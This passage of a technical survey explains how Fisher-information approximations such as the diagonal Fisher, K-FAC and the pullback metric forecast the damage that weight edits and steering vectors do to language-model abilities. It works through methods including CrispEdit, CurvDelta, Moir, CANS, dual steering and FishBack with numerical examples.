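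To test this, they moved all 1.4 billion compressed weights of Qwen3-1.7B by random amounts, up to a fraction ρ of the room available in each cell. They measured the rise in loss on Wikipedia text, using two random draws for each ρ. They forecast this rise using a diagonal empirical Fisher computed from about 49,000 tokens of similar text.

| ρ | Forecast rise in loss (nats) | Measured rise (nats) | Forecast too low by |
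|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.000005 | 0.00008 | 16 times |
| 0.25 | 0.00002 | 0.004 | 196 times |
| 0.5 | 0.00008 | 0.025 | 291 times |
| 0.75 | 0.00019 | 0.065 | 340 times |
| 1 | 0.00034 | 0.13 | 383 times |

The measurement at ρ = 0.125 is mostly noise, because the loss rose in one of the two draws and fell in the other. At every larger ρ, the forecast was hundreds of times too low.

Keeping only the diagonal cannot explain this, because each weight moved independently and was equally likely to go up or down, so the interactions between weights cancel on average. Liu and colleagues suggest two other causes. The second-order approximation may have failed, since the loss grew roughly as ρ^2.43 instead of ρ^2. They also squared the gradient of a loss averaged over 1,024 tokens, which could make the estimate about 1,000 times too low.

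They could not separate these causes, but their results suggest that most of the error came from the averaging used to compute F. Errors from higher-order terms should fade as ρ shrinks, yet the forecast was still 196 times too low at ρ = 0.25. Fitting a quadratic and a cubic term to the measurements at 0.25 and 1 gives a quadratic term about 130 times larger than the forecast. On a second set of texts, the growth exponent was about 2.2, close to the 2 expected from a quadratic term alone. Squaring each token's gradient separately would test whether the averaging is responsible.

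### Ignoring interactions

The diagonal Fisher treats the effect of changing two coordinates together as the sum of their separate effects. Consider

F = [ 1  0.9 ; 0.9  1 ]

The off-diagonal entries of 0.9 mean that the two coordinates affect the output in almost the same way, so their effects add up when both move in the same direction and nearly cancel when they move in opposite directions.

| Edit δ | Full forecast | Diagonal forecast |
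|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| (1, 1) | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| (0.8, 0.8) | 1.2 | 0.64 |

The diagonal forecast predicts the same damage for the first two edits, but one does 19 times as much as the other. It also ranks (0.8, 0.8) as safer than (1, −1), although (0.8, 0.8) does 12 times as much damage. Rescaling the forecast can't fix these errors, because it is too high for one edit and too low for the others.

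The errors can be much larger in high dimensions. With d coordinates, the diagonal forecast can be up to d times too low, and there is no limit to how many times too high it can be. If 4,096 coordinates all interact as strongly as the two above, an edit that raises them equally does about 3,700 times as much damage as forecast. The random movements in *In-Cell Learning* avoided this problem, but a steering vector pushes many coordinates in the same pattern every time. The diagonal Fisher ranked weight changes successfully in the MIXSD experiments, but that success may not carry over to activation edits.

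### Keeping some interactions with K-FAC

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) keeps the interactions within each layer at a manageable cost. A layer multiplies its input activation a by a weight matrix W to give an output s = Wa. Let g be the gradient of the log-probability with respect to s. The gradient for the weight in row i and column j is then g_i a_j, so an entry of the Fisher matrix is an average of the form

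E[g_i g_k a_j a_l]

K-FAC replaces each Fisher entry E[g_i a_j g_k a_l] with E[g_i g_k] × E[a_j a_l]. The input factor A = E[aaᵀ] shows which input directions are active, and the output factor S = E[ggᵀ] shows which output directions affect the predictions. For a change ΔW, the forecast becomes ½ tr(S ΔW A ΔWᵀ). The full Fisher matrix for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 280 trillion entries, while the two factors together have about 34 million.

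K-FAC fails when large activations and large gradients tend to occur on the same tokens, or on different ones. If half the tokens have a² = 4 and g² = 0, and the other half have a² = 0 and g² = 4, the true average of g²a² is zero but K-FAC gives 4. If the large values coincide, the true average is 8 and K-FAC still gives 4. K-FAC also usually ignores interactions between layers. Both errors vary with the direction of the change, so they can affect rankings.

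A steering vector acts like a change to a bias, whose input is always 1. S alone therefore gives the Fisher matrix, apart from interactions between token positions, and we don't need to assume that inputs and gradients are unrelated.

### Editing weights with K-FAC

*CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi et al., 2026) uses K-FAC to insert facts into a model's weights without damaging its other abilities. It computes the two factors on reference text and finds the directions in which the forecast damage is high. It then fine-tunes the model on the new facts, removing those directions from each gradient step.

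The constraint applies to the change in loss minus its first-order term. To second order, this quantity depends only on curvature, and for language models with the usual loss, the curvature matrix equals the Fisher matrix. The constraint therefore limits how much the model's predictions change, but the loss on a particular ability can still rise through the subtracted first-order term.

The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 3,000 edits from ZsRE, a question-answering dataset. "New facts" is the percentage of edited facts the model reproduced in a question-and-answer format.

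| Method | New facts | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Following instructions (IFEval) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.1 | 73.5 | 69.3 | 69.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.8 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 69.3 |
| Adam-NSCL | 16.6 | 39.5 | 29.6 | 69.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 45.5 | 47.7 | 52.7 |
| Fine-tuning one chosen layer | 69.5 | 75.5 | 70.1 | 69.5 |
| CrispEdit | 80.5 | 76.0 | 67.9 | 69.5 |

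CrispEdit taught the model the most facts, with almost no damage to its existing abilities. Fine-tuning a single well-chosen layer protected those abilities equally well without Fisher information, but taught fewer facts. Ordinary fine-tuning left general knowledge intact but cut the model's mathematics score by a third, so testing on MMLU alone would not have revealed the damage.

Adam-NSCL and AlphaEdit protect the space of a layer's inputs. They are designed to find weight changes ΔW for which ΔW a = 0 for every reference activation a, so the layer's output stays the same on all the reference text. Ikram and colleagues prove that this is at least as strict as protecting every direction with non-zero curvature. If the layer's output does not change, the model's predictions do not change either, and the Fisher forecast is zero. The forecast can also be zero when ΔW a is not, because the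 change in output may be in a direction that has no effect on later layers.

The stricter methods did more damage. Ikram and colleagues argue that this is because the strict constraint leaves too little room to learn the new facts, so users of AlphaEdit have to loosen it until it no longer protects the model properly. A constraint based on predictions leaves more room to begin with.

They also tested K-FAC on LeNet-5, an image network small enough to compute the exact curvature. They trained it to recognise digits, then trained it on pictures of clothing while protecting its ability to recognise digits. K-FAC balanced the two tasks nearly as well as exact curvature did, and protecting the input space balanced them less well. EK-FAC, a refinement that re-estimates the sensitivity of each K-FAC direction, performed similarly to K-FAC. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues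 (2026) used K-FAC to rank training examples by their influence on a model's output, and also saw no clear gain from EK-FAC.

In *CurvDelta*, Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026) build a similar constraint into the weight change. They estimate the K-FAC factors with sampled labels, remove the most sensitive directions from each factor, and keep the change inside the remaining space. When they taught mathematics to Gemma-3-1B, a small language model, ordinary fine-tuning lowered its average score on three knowledge benchmarks from 24.2% to 18.1%, while CurvDelta lowered it to 22.9% and improved mathematics almost as much. On Llama-2-7B, though, mixing general text into the training data preserved slightly more knowledge than CurvDelta and taught the model more mathematics.

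Their unlearning experiments test K-FAC's rankings more directly. In these, a model has to forget facts about some fictional authors and remember facts about others. They compared the low-sensitivity directions with equal numbers of random and high-sensitivity directions. The low-sensitivity directions let the model forget more and did less harm to its remaining knowledge. K-FAC had therefore identified safer directions, and its advantage did not come merely from limiting how many were used.

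### How the K-FAC forecast compares with measured damage

Xiao and colleagues also compared the K-FAC forecast with the measured KL divergence on the facts the model should have kept. They trained nine versions of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with CurvLoRA, a low-rank form of their method, varying the learning rate and γ, the share of each factor's sensitivity that the method removed. Four of the nine versions show the pattern.

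| Learning rate | γ | Forecast (nats) | Measured KL (nats) | Forecast too low by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.0000000005 | 0.013 | 25 million times |
| 0.0005 | 0.9 | 0.0000000036 | 0.041 | 11 million times |
| 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0000000058 | 0.039 | 7 million times |
| 0.0005 | 0.5 | 0.000000091 | 0.074 | 0.8 million times |

The forecasts are useless for estimating the amount of damage, but they put 34 of the 36 pairs of versions in the right order. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because raising the learning rate or removing fewer of the sensitive directions increases damage anyway, so a much simpler measure might have ranked the nine versions just as well.

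Multiplying the forecasts by a constant would not make them match the measured damage. From the safest version to the most harmful, the forecast increased 176-fold, while the measured KL divergence increased less than sixfold. A forecast in nats would require fitting a curve to measured damage, and the curve might differ for another kind of edit.

Part of the gap may come from using the same estimate to choose the changes and to forecast their damage. CurvLoRA avoids the directions that K-FAC identifies as harmful, so the remaining damage tends to come from effects K-FAC doesn't capture. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw a similar effect when noise in supposedly harmless directions lowered their network's score. A steering vector optimised to have a low Fisher forecast could have the same problem, so a vector chosen without using F would be a fairer test of the forecast.

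The same experiments raise doubts about how reliably K-FAC limits KL divergence. CrispEdit produced a KL divergence of 0.75 nats, compared with 0.62 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.15 for CurvDelta. Xiao and colleagues point out that CrispEdit removes harmful directions from the gradient, but the Adam optimiser then rescales each coordinate and can put them back. Despite its larger KL divergence, CrispEdit did less damage than ordinary fine-tuning in this setting on a combined measure of the model's remaining knowledge and usefulness, scoring 61.5 compared with 58.1.

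### Which text to average over

Every version of F also depends on the text used to estimate it. For some methods of editing facts, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, show that the choice of text matters even more than it first appears. These methods look for the least harmful change ΔW that maps a set of inputs K to new outputs, which requires ΔW K = R for some matrix R. Minimising the K-FAC forecast under this condition gives

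ΔW = R (KᵀA⁻¹K)⁻¹ KᵀA⁻¹

The output factor S cancels out because the condition already fixes what the layer must output for the new facts. The reference text therefore affects the edit only through the input factor A, by determining which changes count as large.

Researchers usually estimate A from Wikipedia. Kwon and colleagues made 2,000 edits to OLMo-2-7B-Instruct with the editor MEMIT, using three sources of reference text.

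| Reference text | Coding (HumanEval) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Wikipedia sample | 14.0 | 35.2 | 52.7 |
| Wikipedia portion of the Dolma dataset | 23.2 | 37.8 | 55.0 |
| Model's pretraining mixture | 23.8 | 48.5 | 55.2 |

They argue that Wikipedia leaves the activations used for mathematics and code unprotected. The mathematics scores support this, since most of their gain came from the broader mixture, but nearly all of the gain in coding came from switching to a different sample of Wikipedia, so the coding scores don't support it.

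Moir uses text that the model generates after a single random token. This text reflects changes from the model's later training that its pretraining text would miss. In the paper that introduced Moir, Qwen3-8B scored 79.9% on GSM8K after 20,000 AlphaEdit edits with Moir, and 10.9% with Wikipedia text.

*CrispEdit* used Wikipedia as its reference text, and math performance did not drop after 3,000 edits. As few as 100 reference samples were enough to protect the model. The method keeps the output factor, which might make it less sensitive to the choice of text, but the paper also used a different model and far fewer edits than the Qwen3 test.

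A Fisher matrix averaged over general text underestimates damage to specialised abilities. If arithmetic makes up 1% of the reference tokens and an edit affects only arithmetic, averaging over all the text makes the forecast 100 times lower than averaging over arithmetic alone. The edit could then look safer than one that slightly disturbs everything. Computing the matrix only on prompts that test the ability avoids this problem, provided they resemble the benchmark's prompts. For a mathematics benchmark, they should include the working that the model writes before its answer, since an edit can cause a mistake at any step.

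## Applying the damage estimate to activations

The formulas from continual learning estimate the damage from changing a model's weights, and activation edits do not change the weights. The formulas still apply to a steering vector because a steered model computes the same function as a model with one altered bias.

### Steering as a change to a bias

A linear layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W and adds a fixed vector b, the bias. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, point out that adding αv to the layer's output gives

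Wx + b + αv = Wx + (b + αv)

so steering replaces b with b + αv and leaves W as it was. They set this beside two kinds of weight change. LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning, adds the product of two thin matrices, BA, to W.

| Change | Effect on the layer's output |
|---|---|
| Steering vector | αv |
| LoRA | αBAx |
| Fine-tuning one layer | α(ΔWx + Δb) |

Only the steering vector has the same effect on every input. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) makes the same distinction for image-generating models, in which a weight update adds a different term for each token and prompt.

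The last linear layer in a transformer block writes its output into the residual stream, so adding v to the stream after the block is equivalent to adding v to that layer's bias, b. Many language models have no bias there, so b starts at zero. Some researchers fine-tune models by training such vectors. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) froze every weight in several models, added one trainable vector at the end of each layer, and trained the vectors on mathematics problems.

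Steering changes only the bias b, by αv, so the elastic weight consolidation penalty applies directly. The predicted damage is ½ α² vᵀF_b v, where F_b is the part of the Fisher matrix that belongs to the bias. A bias acts on every token, including the user's prompt, but Contrastive Activation Addition adds its vector only after the prompt. For that method, F_b should include gradients only from the tokens that receive the vector.

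The equivalence is weaker for edits that depend on the activation. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper et al., 2026) compares small activation edits with small weight changes in the feed-forward part of a block. This part computes intermediate values m from its input and multiplies them by a final matrix W_d. To first order, editing the input has the same form as changing the weights that produce m. Fine-tuning can also change W_d, which adds a term (ΔW_d)m that can be accounted for by editing the output but not the input.

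Another difference remains even after the block, where the stream holds x + W_d m, the sum of what bypassed the feed-forward layers and what they computed. Changing W_d affects only the second term, while a linear edit to the stream multiplies both terms by the same matrix, so each can produce functions that the other can't. This difference matters for concept erasure, which multiplies the activation by a matrix. It doesn't affect edits that add a constant vector, for which the equivalence stays exact.

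The gap may also be small in practice. Adila and colleagues trained input-dependent edits after each block and came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning on average, while training 0.04% as many parameters.

### Deriving the pullback Fisher metric

We can compute F_b by treating b like any other parameter, but writing F_b in terms of the layers above shows where the sensitivity comes from. Let h be the activation at the edited layer and z = f(h) the final vector, where f is the computation done by the layers in between. The logit for each token y is the dot product of z and that token's output vector w_y.

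A small edit δ to h changes z by about Jδ, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of z with respect to h. J describes how the later layers stretch, shrink and rotate a small change.

The gradient of log p(y) with respect to z is w_y − w̄, where w̄ is the average output vector weighted by the current probabilities. The Fisher information at z is therefore

H = Σ p(y) (w_y − w̄)(w_y − w̄)ᵀ

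This is the covariance of the token output vectors under the current prediction. Moving z matters most along directions where the likely tokens' output vectors differ, because moving along them changes the tokens' relative probabilities.

By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to h is Jᵀ(w_y − w̄). Its average outer product is

G = JᵀHJ

and the forecast is ½ δᵀGδ. Wang and colleagues call G the pullback Fisher metric, because it carries the Fisher information at the output back to an earlier layer. It is the matrix F(h) defined earlier, now split into a part for the later layers and a part for the prediction.

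We can check this on the two-token example. Let z be the single number 2h₁ + h₂, with output vector 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Then J = (2, 1), and since "yes" has probability 0.8, H is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Multiplying JᵀHJ gives 0.64, 0.32, 0.32 and 0.16, the same four entries as before.

The later layers are not linear, so z changes by Jδ plus terms of order δ² from their curvature. These terms do not affect the forecast at second order. Wang and colleagues start from Park and colleagues' exact formula for the KL divergence in terms of z, in which the first-order terms cancel. The remainder is quadratic in the change in z, so the curvature only contributes at order δ³.

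They also show that G at one layer can be computed from G at the next. If M is the Jacobian of a single layer, then G below the layer is MᵀG′M, where G′ is the matrix above it. Because M appears twice, the forecast damage grows with the square of how much each layer stretches a change. If twenty layers each stretched a given change by 10%, the forecast for adding it below them would be 1.1⁴⁰, or about 45, times the forecast for adding it at its original size above them. An edit strength that is safe at one layer is therefore a poor guide to what is safe at another.

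### The link to Gauss–Newton

Researchers who study training methods call the same matrix the generalized Gauss–Newton matrix, which approximates the curvature of a loss. Kunstner and colleagues, who credit the result to James Martens, prove that the Fisher and Gauss–Newton matrices are equal for a class of output distributions called exponential families, which includes the softmax. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives the same result.

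The identity shows what G leaves out. For a question whose right answer is y, the loss is −log p(y|h), and its exact matrix of second derivatives is

JᵀHJ + Σ (w̄ − w_y)ᵢ ∇²fᵢ

where the sum runs over the coordinates of z, and ∇²fᵢ describes how the later layers bend coordinate i. The Gauss–Newton matrix keeps the first term and drops the second. H does not depend on the right answer, so neither does the first term. The second does, through w_y.

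If right answers occur as often as the model predicts, w̄ − w_y averages to zero on each prompt and the second term disappears, which is why KL divergence has no such term. The loss on a benchmark can have one, so its curvature along a steering vector may not equal vᵀGv, even for an infinitesimal edit.

### Adding the vector at every token

Wang and colleagues derive G for one activation and one prediction. Steering usually adds v at many tokens, and attention lets each prediction draw on all the tokens before it. Let J_ts be the Jacobian from the activation at position s to the final vector at position t. The final vector at t then moves by about

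α Σ J_ts v

with the sum over all edited positions s up to t. Writing J_t for the sum of these Jacobians, the forecast for the prediction at t is ½ α² vᵀJ_tᵀH_tJ_t v. The effects of the separate edits add up first, and the squaring comes afterwards.

Suppose the two-token model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, and adding v at one position raises or lowers the gap between the logits by 0.1.

| Edited positions | Total movement of the gap | Forecast (nats) |
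|---|---|---|
| One | 0.1 | 0.0008 |
| Two, same direction | 0.2 | 0.0032 |
| Two, opposite directions | 0 | 0 |
| Ten, same direction | 1.0 | 0.08 |

Adding the separate forecasts would give 0.0016 in both two-position cases. That is half the correct value in one case and far too high in the other. Ten edits that push the same way do 100 times as much damage as one. A forecast from the last token alone could therefore be badly wrong for a vector added throughout a long prompt, and the error could vary between abilities whose prompts differ in length.

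The common version of K-FAC has this problem too. *Mind the Approximation* (2026) explains that a layer's gradient is a sum over tokens, so its Fisher matrix includes a term for every pair of tokens. K-FAC-expand, described in *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2023), ignores the pairs of different tokens. K-FAC-reduce keeps information about those pairs because it sums over tokens first.

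Predictions at different positions combine in the opposite order, with squaring before addition. As Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, the KL divergence for a whole response is the sum of the expected divergences at each of its tokens.

*CANS* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) samples a continuation from the unedited model and squares the gradient of the whole continuation's log-probability. This gives the right answer on average, even though it seems to break the rule above. Given the text so far, the gradient for the next token averages to zero over the model's own predictions, so the products of gradients from different tokens also average to zero. With a dataset's text in place of sampled text, these products would no longer average to zero. Dividing by the number of tokens before squaring would bring back the error in the continual-learning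 libraries.

When a model generates text, one changed word early in a response alters the context for everything after it. KL(p‖q), where p is the unedited model and q is the steered model, averages over text that the unedited model generates, so a forecast can use that text. The reverse divergence, KL(q‖p), averages over text that the steered model generates. Entesari and colleagues prove that, to first order in the size of the edit, a Fisher matrix computed on the unedited model's text still gives the correct gradient of the reverse divergence.

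Their result holds for a fixed response length, and their error bounds grow with the number of steered tokens, so the forecast may be less reliable for a long mathematical solution than for a one-letter answer at the same α. They also add their vectors just before the logits, where an edit can affect later tokens only through the tokens the model has generated. A vector added in a middle layer also affects later tokens through attention.

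### Forecasting a single vector

When the vector v is already known, the forecast needs only vᵀGv, which depends on Jv, the rate at which the final vector moves as α increases from zero. This avoids building G and J in full. For activations with 4,096 coordinates, G has about 17 million entries, and building J takes thousands of runs through the later layers for each prompt.

The variance formula for logit shifts gives the most convenient form. If r_y is the rate at which the logit of token y changes with α, then

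vᵀGv = Var(r_y)

with tokens weighted by probability as before. Entesari and colleagues prove this for edits just before the output, but the chain rule extends it to any layer, with r_y = w_yᵀJv. The forecast for a prompt can be computed as follows:

1. Run the unedited model and record its probabilities at each token to be predicted.
2. Run it again with a tiny multiple of v, εv, added at every position that the real edit would change, and once more with −εv.
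3. Subtract the two sets of logits and divide by 2ε to get r_y for each token in the vocabulary.
4. Take the variance of r_y at each prediction, average over predictions, and multiply by ½ α².

Wang and colleagues use the same finite difference, with ε = 0.0001, to compute Jv in models with 8 billion parameters. Adding v at all the edited positions at once in step 2 also performs the sum over positions.

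For example, let tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and let their logits change at rates 1, −1 and 0. The average rate is 0.5 and the variance is 0.65. At α = 0.2 the forecast is ½ × 0.04 × 0.65 = 0.013 nats, and the exact KL divergence is 0.0122.

Applying the estimate to activations avoids most of the approximations that cause problems for weights. The estimate uses the variance over the whole vocabulary, so it doesn't require sampling labels and can't be biased by dataset labels. It also includes all interactions between coordinates and between edited positions. Its accuracy still depends on the choice of text and the size of the edit.

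Measuring the rates by running the model with a small edit εv weakens the case for using Fisher information, because running it with the full edit αv would measure the KL divergence directly. The forecast saves time mainly when there are many candidate edits to compare. One set of rates covers every edit strength, and the rates for two vectors give a forecast for any combination of them. Designing a new vector to do little damage requires more of the Fisher information matrix G, since there is not yet a v to test.

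### A separate forecast for each ability

For an edit at many positions, the ability-specific Fisher for ability k becomes

G_k = E[J_tᵀH_tJ_t]

averaged over the ability's prompts and the tokens to be predicted in each response.

Suppose that a layer has two coordinates and that

G_arithmetic = diag(0.5, 0.02) and G_trivia = diag(0.05, 0.3)

where diag lists the entries on the diagonal and all others are zero. For v = (1, 0) and α = 0.6, the forecast is ½ × 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.09 nats for arithmetic and ½ × 0.36 × 0.05 = 0.009 nats for trivia. The table adds two other vectors of length one at the same strength, and shows what a single Fisher matrix averaged over both abilities would predict.

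| Steering vector | Arithmetic | Trivia | Averaged matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.090 | 0.009 | 0.050 |
| (0, 1) | 0.004 | 0.054 | 0.029 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.035 | 0.038 | 0.036 |

Under the averaged matrix, (0, 1) appears to be the safest of the three vectors, even though it would damage trivia the most. The averaged matrix also doesn't show that (1, 0) would damage arithmetic ten times as much as trivia.

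The damage estimates are in nats per predicted token. A divergence of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 0.2 nats over a 200-token solution, but only 0.001 nats for a one-letter answer. Abilities can be compared by damage per token or per response, and the choice can change how they rank.

If none of the prompts' logits respond to a direction, its forecast is zero for every ability, and adding it to v leaves every forecast unchanged. More prompts of the same kind won't change this. The zero forecast holds only to second order and only for the prompts included. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in studying whether a steering vector can be recovered from a model's outputs. It uses a simpler model in which the logits carry random noise, so its Fisher matrix is a sum of JᵀJ over prompts, without the weighting by H.

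Using G_k to predict damage to each ability separately has been derived but is not yet an established method. CANS, which comes closest, multiplies each neuron in the feed-forward layers by its own coefficient, for example to make a model refuse harmful requests. For a given predicted total KL divergence, the best change to neuron j's coefficient is proportional to g_j/F_j, where g_j is the rate at which raising the coefficient helps the target behaviour and F_j is the neuron's diagonal Fisher entry. Wu and colleagues add a constant to each F_j so that the coefficients of neurons with tiny entries do not change too much.

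In tests that halved the activations of 8,000 neurons at a time, nearly all the quadratic forecasts fell within 20% of the measured KL divergence. They were far more accurate than the K-FAC forecasts for CurvLoRA. In a separate test, scores on general benchmarks tended to be lower when KL divergence was larger. Both results support individual steps in the forecast, although rescaling neurons differs from adding a constant vector.

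Wu and colleagues estimate one F for all abilities, from continuations of Wikipedia passages. Replacing the passages with instruction-following prompts gave a similar tradeoff between steering and average capability. This suggests that the choice of prompts may matter little when the goal is to protect capability in general, but it doesn't show whether separate matrices estimated from arithmetic and trivia prompts would correctly predict which ability an edit damages more. One could test this by estimating F separately for each ability and comparing the predicted damage with the results on each benchmark.

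### Why the forecast cannot tell help from harm

CANS treats the target behaviour and the model's other abilities differently. The gain in the target behaviour has a first-order term, g_jΔ_j for a change Δ_j to neuron j's coefficient, which can be positive or negative. The cost to other abilities, measured by KL divergence, has only a second-order term, which is never negative. The loss on a task generally has a slope as well:

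change in loss ≈ sα + ½ cα²

Here s is the slope and c the curvature of the loss along v. Suppose s = −0.1 and c = 0.5 for some ability.

| α | First-order part | Second-order part | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | +0.02 | 0.01 | +0.03 |
| 0.2 | −0.02 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.4 | −0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −0.06 | 0.09 | +0.03 |

The edit lowers the loss for any α between 0 and 0.4. Even if c equals the Fisher value vᵀG_k v, a Fisher forecast includes only the second-order part of the change in loss. It would therefore predict the same damage at α = −0.2 and α = 0.2, although the loss rises at −0.2 and falls at 0.2. It would also predict nine times as much damage at 0.6 as at −0.2, although the loss rises by the same amount at both.

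The second-order part outweighs the first-order part only when α is larger than 2|s|/c, which is 0.4 here. The quadratic approximation to KL divergence is most accurate for small edits, but the loss from those edits depends mostly on the first-order term, which the approximation leaves out. At larger strengths that term matters less, but the approximation becomes less reliable.

Finding the slope s takes almost no extra computation if the right answers are known. On a single prompt, s is the average of the rates r_y, weighted by the model's probabilities, minus the rate for the right answer. In the three-token example the average is 0.5, so s is −0.5 if A is right, 1.5 if B is right and 0.5 if C is right. A step of α = 0.2 changes the loss by about −0.09, +0.31 or +0.11 respectively, but the KL divergence is 0.0122 nats in every case. Fisher information measures how much the rates vary, so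 it can't be used to tell whether the right answer's rate is above or below the average, which determines the sign of s.

These slopes may not cancel over a benchmark if the model's probabilities don't match how often its answers are right. Their average is negative when v tends to raise the right answers by more than expected from the model's probabilities, as a vector that corrects a systematic mistake would. A forecast with both terms needs labelled questions but no benchmark runs at full strength. It would be a local model of the loss, broadly similar to Su and Zhang's first-order model for weights, and Fisher information would supply only part of it.

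Two studies of steering side effects separate the size of a change from its sign. Ong and colleagues forecast how much a behaviour will change separately from which way it will change. They find that the size depends largely on the affected behaviour, while the sign depends on how that behaviour interacts with the one being steered. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) studies features, which are directions in the activations that a separate network has learned to pick out. To first order, adding αd changes a later feature by α times the feature's gradient along d, which can be positive or negative. The study uses this formula only to motivate its choice of predictors and does not test it as a forecast.

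The missing slope matters little if it is close to zero, as it seems to be for broad competence. Xu and colleagues measured utility, roughly the probability that a model gives a coherent and relevant answer whichever way it leans on the steered concept. Utility generally peaked near α = 0 and fell in both directions. A particular ability could still have a sizeable slope. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, steering Llama-2-7B away from toxic text raised its average score on three capability benchmarks from 36.5% to 37.9%. Some of this small gain may be noise, but the damage estimate could not have predicted any gain because it is never negative.

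## Fisher-based estimates for steering vectors

A damage forecast can help researchers choose an edit as well as judge one. Many directions can change a behaviour by the same amount, so researchers can look for the one with the least predicted damage. Dual steering and FishBack, both from 2026, estimate this damage from Fisher information. COAST estimates it from the activations themselves, which are easier to measure but don't show what the model's output depends on.

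The Fisher forecast is also very accurate for small edits to real models. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) made small changes to the activations of 11 models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters, at three depths in each. Across 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, the measured KL divergence was between 0.95 and 1.22 times the forecast, ½ δᵀGδ, with a median ratio of 1.000 and without fitting a scale factor.

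### Dual steering

Park and colleagues steer the final vector z, from which the model computes its logits. They assume a linear probe, a vector β for which the log-odds of a concept (such as female rather than male) equal βᵀz plus a constant. Ordinary steering adds a multiple of β to z. Park and colleagues object that β is a rule for scoring vectors rather than a displacement, and that adding it to z makes sense only if steps of equal length change the model's output by the same amount in every direction.

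Their alternative is to look at every vector z′ with the desired score, βᵀz′ = c, and take the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original prediction. The gradient of KL(p_z ‖ p_z′) with respect to z′ is w̄(z′) − w̄(z), where w̄ is the average output vector weighted by the token probabilities. At the minimum this gradient must be parallel to β, because otherwise a small move that kept the score at c could lower the divergence further. Therefore

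w̄(z′) = w̄(z) + tβ

for some number t. Dual steering adds the probe to the average output vector instead of adding it to z. Unlike the quadratic forecast, this result is exact for edits of any size.

Suppose the next word can only be "father", "mother" or "friend", with output vectors (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The log-odds of "mother" over "father" are 2z₁, so β = (2, 0). The table shows the result when each method makes "mother" and "father" equally likely.

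| | Change in z | "father" | "mother" | "friend" | Total KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | none | 70% | 5% | 25% | 0 |
| Ordinary steering | (1.32, 0) | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.386 |
| Dual steering | (1.32, −0.70) | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25% | 0.336 |

Ordinary steering lowers the probability of "father", and much of the lost probability moves to "friend", which is unrelated to the concept. Dual steering also lowers the logit of "friend", so its probability stays at 25%.

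Park and colleagues prove that dual steering protects unrelated content in this way whenever the distribution splits into two factors, one for the concept and one for everything else. The total KL divergence then becomes

m × KL(concept) + KL(content)

where m is the original probability of all the paired words, such as "father" and "mother", and the content distribution treats each pair as a single item. Fixing the probe's score fixes the first term, so the edit that minimises the total also minimises the second.

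The proof requires the probe's score to determine the concept's probability exactly. It did not in the paper's experiments, where dual-steered vectors usually gave the concept a lower probability than vectors from ordinary text with the same score.

There is also a practical obstacle. The average output vector can't leave the region spanned by the individual output vectors, so one can't keep adding β to it. Park and colleagues therefore take many small steps Δz, each proportional to the solution of

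(H + τI) Δz = β

H is the Fisher information at z, and τ is a small positive number. Without τ, the equation may have no solution. For example, if the model assigns probability only to "father" and "uncle", H contains no information about the direction from "father" to "mother". With τ included, the first steps spread the probability over more words, and H then contains information about the concept.

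They tested dual steering on Gemma-3-4B, with concepts such as verb endings and English versus French, and on MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches images with captions. At equal concept probability, it did better than ordinary steering on three measures of off-target change: how much probability stayed on the paired words, the KL divergence of the content distribution, and how far the items in that distribution changed rank. Ordinary steering sometimes kept the KL divergence low, especially when β was the difference between two mean final vectors, but it could still reorder the unrelated words.

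These results support a better choice of steering direction at the last step before the logits. But people usually steer at middle layers, where later layers transform the edit before it reaches the logits.

### The cheapest direction at a middle layer

Wang and colleagues extend the idea to middle layers with FishBack. If J is the Jacobian from the edited layer to z, an edit δ changes the probe's score by about qᵀδ, where q = Jᵀβ. FishBack looks for the edit that changes the score by a chosen amount ρ with the smallest predicted movement of the output:

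minimise ½ δᵀGδ subject to qᵀδ = ρ

At the minimum, the gradient Gδ is parallel to q, so Gδ = νq for some number ν. This gives δ = νG†q, where G† is the pseudoinverse, which inverts G in the directions that affect the output and ignores the rest. Putting this into the constraint gives ν = ρ/(qᵀG†q), and so

δ = ρ G†q / (qᵀG†q)

with a forecast of ρ²/(2qᵀG†q) nats. If G were the identity matrix, the answer would be a step along q. At the last layer, where J is the identity, G†q becomes H†β, which is the direction of a small dual-steering step.

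For example, let G = diag(1, 0.04), q = (1, 1) and ρ = 1. Equal steps along the two coordinates raise the score by the same amount, but the predicted damage is 25 times smaller along the second.

| Direction | Edit δ | Forecast (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Along q | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.130 |
| G†q | (0.04, 0.96) | 0.019 |
| Regularised, τ = 0.52 | (0.27, 0.73) | 0.047 |

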